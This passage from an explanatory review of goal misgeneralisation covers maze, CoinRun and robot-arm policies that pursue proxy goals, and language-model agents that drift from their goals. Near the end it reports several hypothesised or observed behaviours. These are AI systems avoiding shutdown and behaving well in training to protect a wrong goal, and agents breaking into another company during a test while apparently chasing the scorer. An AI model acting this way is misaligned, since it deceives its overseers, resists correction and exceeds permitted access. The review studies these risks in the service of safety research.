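| Picture | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| First agent's activations | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

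Both did far better than any of the earlier methods, but the second seemed to ignore the coin. It asked for the expert's help near ledges, where coins often lay and where the expert could choose the right jump. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the first agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Their evidence does not fully support this, because they used activations from just one late layer, and earlier layers may contain information about the coin. The network that received these activations may also have relied on ledges because they were an easier clue. Langosco and colleagues found that the coin influences such agents at least slightly, and the maze network's middle layers track the cheese well.

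The result still suggests that an agent trained where the coin's position never mattered may not become more uncertain when the coin moves, so its uncertainty is a poor way to detect the change. The researchers also did not account for the expert's time, although they recorded how often each agent asked for help.

### Letting someone choose between the goals

An agent can also learn from new levels without receiving rewards in them. Armstrong and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent on ordinary levels, then let it continue learning in levels with the coin moved, where it got no reward information. The agent could learn from these levels that the coin and the end of the level can be in different places, but not which of the two was the goal. A person settled this by choosing between two candidate goals, which takes very little effort as long as the right goal is among them.

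Designers could also state the goal in words. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite Starace (2023), who gave agents a natural-language description of the task to encourage them to learn the intended goal. A reward of +1 in the corner fits both "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner", but an instruction can specify which is intended. This helps only if the agent has learned what the words refer to. If every training episode comes with the same instruction, the network can ignore it and still learn to go to the corner. The agent needs practice with several instructions, such as going to a gem in one episode and to the cheese in the next, so that it has to use the words to earn its reward.

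### Feedback from a language model

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, gave the supervisor's role to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI that newer systems have long since overtaken. They used the Procgen maze with the cheese in a region of varying size at the top right, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They trained an agent on the game's own reward for two thirds of 75 million steps, then paused.
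2. They showed GPT-4 Turbo samples of the agent's runs and asked how the training might fail. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location could not be told apart.
3. They recorded 158 runs with the cheese placed anywhere, formed 1,800 pairs and asked GPT-4 Turbo which run in each pair was better. A second network learned to predict these preferences and so became a new reward.
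4. They finished the agent's training on the original levels, with the new reward in place of the old one.

GPT-4 Turbo couldn't solve the mazes itself. Its answers also tended to favor whichever run came second, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. The resulting agents scored higher in the test than agents trained only on the game's reward at region sizes 2 to 7 and 9. The largest gain was at size 4, and there was no gain at size 1, where the cheese was always in the same place.

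Training failed at size 1 because the final stage used the original levels, in which every path to the cheese was also a path to the corner, so even a perfect reward could not have separated the two goals. With a larger region, some levels did separate them, and the agent may have learned more from those levels with the new reward than with the old one. Nait El Barj and Sautory suggest that the new reward penalised going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

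If researchers can generate mazes with the cheese anywhere, it would normally be simpler to train the agent in them. Nait El Barj and Sautory assume that they can watch the agent in such mazes but have no reward there, or can't change the training levels. This restriction is realistic for some systems outside games, where people can judge a recorded run more easily than they can write a reward for it.

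Their method also corrects the agent late, after most of its training. This may be a disadvantage, because the early preferences of Brown and Young's maze agents outlasted a change of target. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of the training stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably. The same distinguishing levels might therefore work better at the start of training than at the end. But the agents whose preferences persisted had only the new target in their second-stage mazes, so pursuing the old one never reduced their reward. Distinguishing levels would directly penalise pursuing the old proxy, and might remove it even late in training.

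## Robot and language-model agents, and what the results imply for them

The networks in the mazes and in CoinRun learned from scratch in a single game, without any description of the goal. Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs arm movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on a large collection of images and text, train it further on recordings of robots, and then fine-tune it on demonstrations of particular tasks. Many of these networks have several billion parameters, about a thousand times as many as the maze network.

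Fine-tuning on demonstrations trains the policy to reproduce the recorded movements, so there is usually no reward, and the intended goal is whatever the instruction asks for. The moved-target test still applies, because if an object is in the same place in every demonstration, a policy that reaches for that place reproduces the movements as well as one that reaches for the object.

### Robot tasks with objects in fixed places

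Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks that developers use to compare policies. The best policies complete well over 90% of them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test scenes are the training scenes with the objects moved imperceptibly. In the Object suite, the arm must put a named grocery item into a basket. According to *ManipScope* (2026), the target occupies only two positions across the suite's ten tasks, so a policy could learn an object's name as a position, with "soup" meaning one spot on the table and "butter" the other.

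To test this, Zhou and colleagues swapped the objects' positions. The policies OpenVLA and π0 then completed none of the tasks. A newer policy, π0.5, completed 38% of them in its best suite and 8% in its worst. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes a similar test with five tasks, in which swapping two objects reduced success to 0%, even for a policy further trained with reinforcement learning.

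Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found smaller losses when they changed the scene's layout. They also changed the arm's starting pose, the robot equivalent of moving the start on the five-by-five grid. The table gives success rates for eight of their ten policies, leaving out two variants of OpenVLA-OFT.

| Policy | Original scenes | Layout changed | Arm's starting pose changed |
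|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 31.6% | 4.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 77.1% | 37.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 70.4% | 6.6% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 70.3% | 24.8% |
| NORA | 87.9% | 63.9% | 41.1% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 39.4% | 30.2% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 34.3% | 50.3% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 76.5% | 36.7% |

The 70.4% figure for π0 is consistent with its zero in the swap test, because some of the layout changes only added unrelated objects, and the others moved the target without changing its relation to the objects named in the instruction. When Fei and colleagues separated the two kinds of change, five of the policies did well with added objects but much worse when the target had moved.

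### Success at different distances

Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, tested how far an object can move before a policy fails. They ran π0.5 on ten tasks from the Object suite, with the target 7 to 35 centimetres from its usual place. They compared π0.5 with their own policy, RageVLA, trained on scenes with the objects in random places. The ranges in the table cover two directions of movement, with 200 runs for each direction and distance.

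| Distance moved | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91–92% | 98–99.5% |
| 14 cm | 59.5–61% | 88–94% |
| 21 cm | 18.5–39.5% | 83.5–90.5% |
| 28 cm | 7–10.5% | 49.5–86.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 26–44.5% |

At 35 centimetres, half the runs were impossible for any policy, for example because the object was out of the arm's reach. In the remaining runs, RageVLA succeeded 52% to 83% of the time and π0.5 never succeeded.

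An arm that always closed its gripper on the old spot would fail at 14 centimetres, because this type of gripper opens only about 8 centimetres. But π0.5 still succeeded in about 60% of runs at that distance, so it must have adjusted to what the cameras showed. The gradual decline fits the strategy suggested for the maze network, of heading for the familiar area and then looking for the target nearby.

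Singh and Kanjilal work for the company that developed RageVLA, and they trained it only once. Their comparison is still useful because they ran both policies in the same scenes, and their score for π0.5 in the swap test (19.5%) was close to its published score (17%).

### Where the arm goes

Zhou and colleagues observed where the arm went, which success rates alone don't show. Even when they moved the object only slightly, the arm went towards the object's original location. When they removed the object, the arm closed its gripper on the empty spot. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, the arm picked up the soup. The object named in the instruction was missing from these last two scenes, so they show that the policy did not check for it, but not which object it would have chosen if both had been present.

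*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports that a robot arm controlled by either π0 or π0.5 mostly returned to the training locations after an object had moved. In one test, the arm reached the moved object in only 29 of 200 runs. When the researchers cut a direct pathway from the instruction to the action, the number rose to 64. The same cut barely affected the original scenes, where the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs.

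Cutting the instruction pathway showed that the arm had some ability to reach for the moved object, much as disabling the habit in Packard and McGaugh's rats showed that they still remembered the place. The arm still missed the object in 136 of 200 runs, so this pathway explains only part of the failure.

The same experiments suggest that similar failures can have different causes inside the network. When the object was moved, the attention linked to its name followed it to the new location in π0.5 but not in π0. Attention measures how strongly one part of the network's input influences the processing of another, so it is only indirect evidence of what the network has detected. But it suggests that π0.5 often located the object and still reached for the old place, while π0 may not have located it at all.

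A correction that left the policy's parameters unchanged raised success in the Object suite's swap test from 16.6% to 40.8%, so the policy must already have had the skills needed for the extra successes. This supports calling many of the original failures goal misgeneralisation under Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires a policy capable of the intended task.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes another failure in which a robot arm kept its skill. The arm selected the wrong object but followed that object when it moved, which a policy that only replayed a recorded movement would not have done.

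Many other robot failures are capability failures. Changing the arm's starting pose reduced π0's success from 94.2% to 6.6%, a much larger drop than changing the layout caused. A policy that had robustly learned to go to a place, like policy B on the five-by-five grid, should have done better. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, also found that policies in unfamiliar scenes often seemed to attempt the right thing but did it badly.

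Newer policies have largely overcome the weakness to new starting poses. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success on the starting-pose part of LIBERO-Plus and 87.8% on the whole benchmark. The researchers still consider large rearrangements of objects an unsolved problem for their method.

An experiment in *LTM* (2026) is harder to classify. A real robot had to move a requested number of objects, from one to four, out of a box. A version of π0.5 without memory succeeded in 11.25% of trials on average. It tended to keep removing objects until about as many were left as in a typical training scene. This looks like a proxy goal of making the box resemble those scenes. But without memory, the policy couldn't track how many objects it had moved, so it failed at least partly because it lacked the ability to count them. With a memory of earlier steps, the average success rate rose to 82.5%.

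### How the instruction loses its influence

To test whether robot policies use their written instructions, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed in the Object suite, though it fell considerably in a suite of longer tasks. They then named a different object from the same scene in the instruction, such as butter instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the runs they examined, the arm picked up the original object. The policy could still grasp and carry objects, but it did the task that went with the scene instead of the one in the instruction.

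Other policies use the instruction to choose among familiar behaviours. In LIBERO's Goal suite, all ten tasks share one layout, so a policy cannot tell from the image alone which task to do. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* reports that altered instructions in this suite led policies to carry out other tasks from their training, even when those tasks did not satisfy the request. The policies therefore used the instruction more to select a learned task than to identify the goal it described.

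*APT* (2026) attributes part of the problem to an imbalance in the training data. A demonstration with 200 steps, for example, gives the policy 200 pairs of picture and action but only one instruction. The policy can learn to predict most of the movements from the pictures alone, so training does little to make it use the instruction.

The way developers combine datasets can strengthen this effect. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. In a simulated scene, they asked three policies to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead picked up a drink can, which is a task from a different part of the collection.

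Xing and colleagues explain this with a measure of how strongly a task-relevant factor u, such as the object's position, goes together with an irrelevant factor v, such as the camera's viewpoint:

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

H measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. I is the number of bits by which knowing one factor reduces uncertainty about the other. The result is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints, it simplifies to

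Ī = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the uncertainties about task and viewpoint within each dataset.

If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, the task and viewpoint uncertainties are each 2 bits in both datasets, C is 8 and Ī is 1/3. The association is weaker overall, but the viewpoint still identifies the dataset and so rules out half the tasks. It rules out fewer if some tasks are recorded from the viewpoints of both datasets.

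Xing and colleagues tested this on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0 on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another from viewpoint B, then swapped the viewpoints. The policy succeeded in only 20% of cases and often carried out the task it had been trained on from that viewpoint, using the camera angle as a proxy rather than a location. When they added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both viewpoints, success rose to 75% and the policy stopped carrying out the wrong task.

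### Language models in grids and other tasks

A language model can attempt a navigation task without fine-tuning. In the experiments by Arghal and colleagues, rotating the text grids did not significantly affect GPT-OSS-20B's performance, but the model did worse on harder grids. The share of its moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97.3% in 7-by-7 grids to 78.7% in 15-by-15 grids, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in mazes with no loops.

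To find out how many of these mistakes came from a misjudged map, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to predict each square's contents from the model's activations. The maps were about 70% to 75% accurate and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true locations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on these maps.

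This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate map, which would make them capability failures. The evidence is modest, because with only four possible moves some agreement would occur by chance, and overall the model's moves fitted the real grid better (about 87%) than the reconstructed one (82.5%). Arghal and colleagues also copied activations from runs with the goal elsewhere. This changed the model's choices only when they copied activations in all layers at once, so they found no single part of the model that controls the destination in the way channel 55 partly does in the maze network.

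The most interesting failure in these grids was the model's tendency to move toward a key that opened nothing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the association came from pretraining rather than the task, and the experimenters found it only because they thought to add a key.

An experiment in Shah and colleagues' 2022 paper shows that examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. They asked Gopher, a language model from Google DeepMind, to evaluate simple sums with unknown quantities. In the examples they gave it, the model first asked for the value of each unknown. When a new sum had no unknowns, Gopher often still asked a needless question before answering. The examples fitted "ask for what you need" and "ask something before you answer" equally well. Gopher is now an old model, but it had about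 80,000 times as many parameters as the maze network.

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tests whether a language-model agent keeps to its goal during a long task. The agent trades stocks to meet a goal given in its system instructions, and sometimes it also faces a competing goal. One score counts how often the agent buys stocks that serve the competing goal or saves money it should have invested. When the agent first has to pursue a temporary goal, another score counts its failures to sell the stocks that served that goal once the temporary phase is over. Keeping those stocks resembles collecting shields after the monsters have gone.

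Goal drift can come from the conversation so far, whereas goal misgeneralisation comes from what the system learned in training. A closer counterpart to the cheese experiment would fine-tune a language model on grids with the goal always in one corner, then test it with the goal elsewhere.

### The case for concern about more capable systems

Langosco, Shah, Ngo and their co-authors draw similar conclusions for advanced AI. A correct reward can fit several goals, so good performance in training does not show which one the system has learned. If it has learned the wrong one, greater ability makes the consequences worse, as it did for the sphere-visiting agent, because the system can pursue that goal in more situations and past more obstacles.

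Ngo and colleagues add in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that many different large-scale goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. A system that understood how its developers train and test it might also behave well to protect a wrong goal, because bad behaviour would lead them to change that goal. Training would then reward the wrong goal and the right one equally. The mouse and the robot arms did nothing of this kind, so this part of the case rests on argument rather than moved-target tests.

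Shah and colleagues' tree-harvesting example shows how a system can create the new situation by becoming more competent. An agent in a grid earns reward for cutting down trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. The agent never stops learning, so there is no separate test phase. At first it cuts trees slowly and the forest stays dense. As it gets better, it cuts them faster than they grow back, until almost none are left and its reward collapses. It eventually learns to harvest sustainably.

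A simplified forest shows why the early experience did not teach restraint. Suppose the forest has room for 100 trees, and after each round one new tree grows for every ten left standing. An agent that can at first cut only five trees a round does no lasting damage, so "cut as many trees as possible" and "cut as many as the forest can sustain" require the same behaviour. The two goals conflict once the agent can cut 15 trees a round.

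| Harvest | What happens to the forest | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 trees a round | Grows back every time | 90 | 180 |
| 15 trees a round while they last | Gone in the tenth round | About 147 | About 147 |

The fast agent is ahead until round 16, so its rewards support the wrong goal for quite a long time. The reward eventually corrects it, but only after the forest is gone. Continued training is therefore a remedy only if the damage is reversible and the system still accepts correction.

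The example is also limited as evidence about goals, because the agent may have been unable to predict how its cutting would affect regrowth. In that case, the collapse was partly a failure of ability. Shah and colleagues treat it as goal misgeneralisation because the agent competently did something that had coincided with the intended goal until then.

Incidents outside controlled experiments are harder to interpret because investigators usually can't repeat them with different training. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test's scorer worked. This motivation could have come from a reward given for high scores however the agents got them, or from a correct reward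 under which they learned to pursue scores as a proxy for the intended goal.

### Objections to extending the results

π0 and OpenVLA had billions of parameters and extensive pretraining, but they still failed in the robot tests when objects traded places. These failures counter much of the objection that networks of a few million parameters may learn crude rules because they are trained on only one game, while a large pretrained model can already distinguish a soup can from a patch of table. RageVLA did far better with only 0.21 billion parameters, so varied positions in the training data, together with an explicit list of the objects' locations as input, more than made up for its smaller size.

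Singh and Kanjilal checked that RageVLA used this list by leaving the pictures unchanged and giving each object in the list the position of another. Success in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, although a memorised movement would still have worked there. Their experiments don't separate the effect of the list from that of the training data. They also don't show that pretraining is useless, since a pretrained policy with equally varied demonstrations might do even better. The robot results show that the benefits of pretraining don't reliably survive narrow fine-tuning. Fang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on actions can weaken the original model's general reasoning.

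Another objection is that the maze experiments are artificial, since the cheese was always in the corner and real training data is rarely so uniform. This is only partly true of CoinRun, whose designers put the coin at the end for other reasons. LIBERO is a better counterexample because it was designed to measure how robots learn, yet its demonstrations link objects to places so closely that policies with scores above 90% can fail completely after a swap. The training thresholds in the grid worlds also show that the link doesn't have to be perfect. Larger and more varied datasets make any particular coincidence less likely, but they also contain many more coincidences that nobody has looked for.

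The third objection is that future systems will receive their goals in language, which rules out many wrong interpretations. In the LIBERO tests, however, a robot policy could do without the instruction or use it only to recall a remembered place. The objection is stronger for general language models. GPT-OSS-20B followed its instruction equally well when the goal was elsewhere in the grid, presumably because it was trained on far more varied language than any robot policy is. But it was still drawn to useless keys, which shows that understanding the instruction does not remove every competing association.

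The most practical objection is that the problem is easy to fix. Moving the coin in a few training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent, and adding a third object filmed from two viewpoints eliminated the shortcut in π0. If developers can fix the problem by varying the training data, it may be an ordinary engineering fault.

Varying the training data works well once someone has identified the proxy, but it takes care. Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints in a training set from two to ten by giving every task its own viewpoint. One of their policies then never succeeded in unfamiliar combinations, because each viewpoint now identified a single task. In their other experiments, policies stopped relying on the shortcut before they had learned to do the task well, much as CoinRun agents trained with more misplaced coins failed in other ways. A developer who looked only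 at success rates could conclude too early that the added variety had not helped.

Varying robot data also takes a lot of work. Singh and Kanjilal produced more than 130,000 demonstrations by cutting human recordings into segments and recalculating the movements for new object positions. A simulator then checked that each new demonstration completed the task. Fei and colleagues built a training set of over 20,000 varied recordings, but left out moved targets because the movements they generated automatically were not reliable enough. A system that works with people, companies or other software may have no simulator that can produce and check the missing cases.

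One possible way around this is to have a language model write a program for each task instead of training a policy to imitate movements. Singh and Kanjilal describe a system, ASPIRE, that does this, and they report high success after objects have moved. In one comparison, writing and debugging the program took about an hour and cost $12 to $18 per task for the two most successful language models. The program can look up where the named object is now, and a person can read it to see which object and location it uses. But the language model that writes the program is also a trained network, and reading the program does not show what goals that network has learned.
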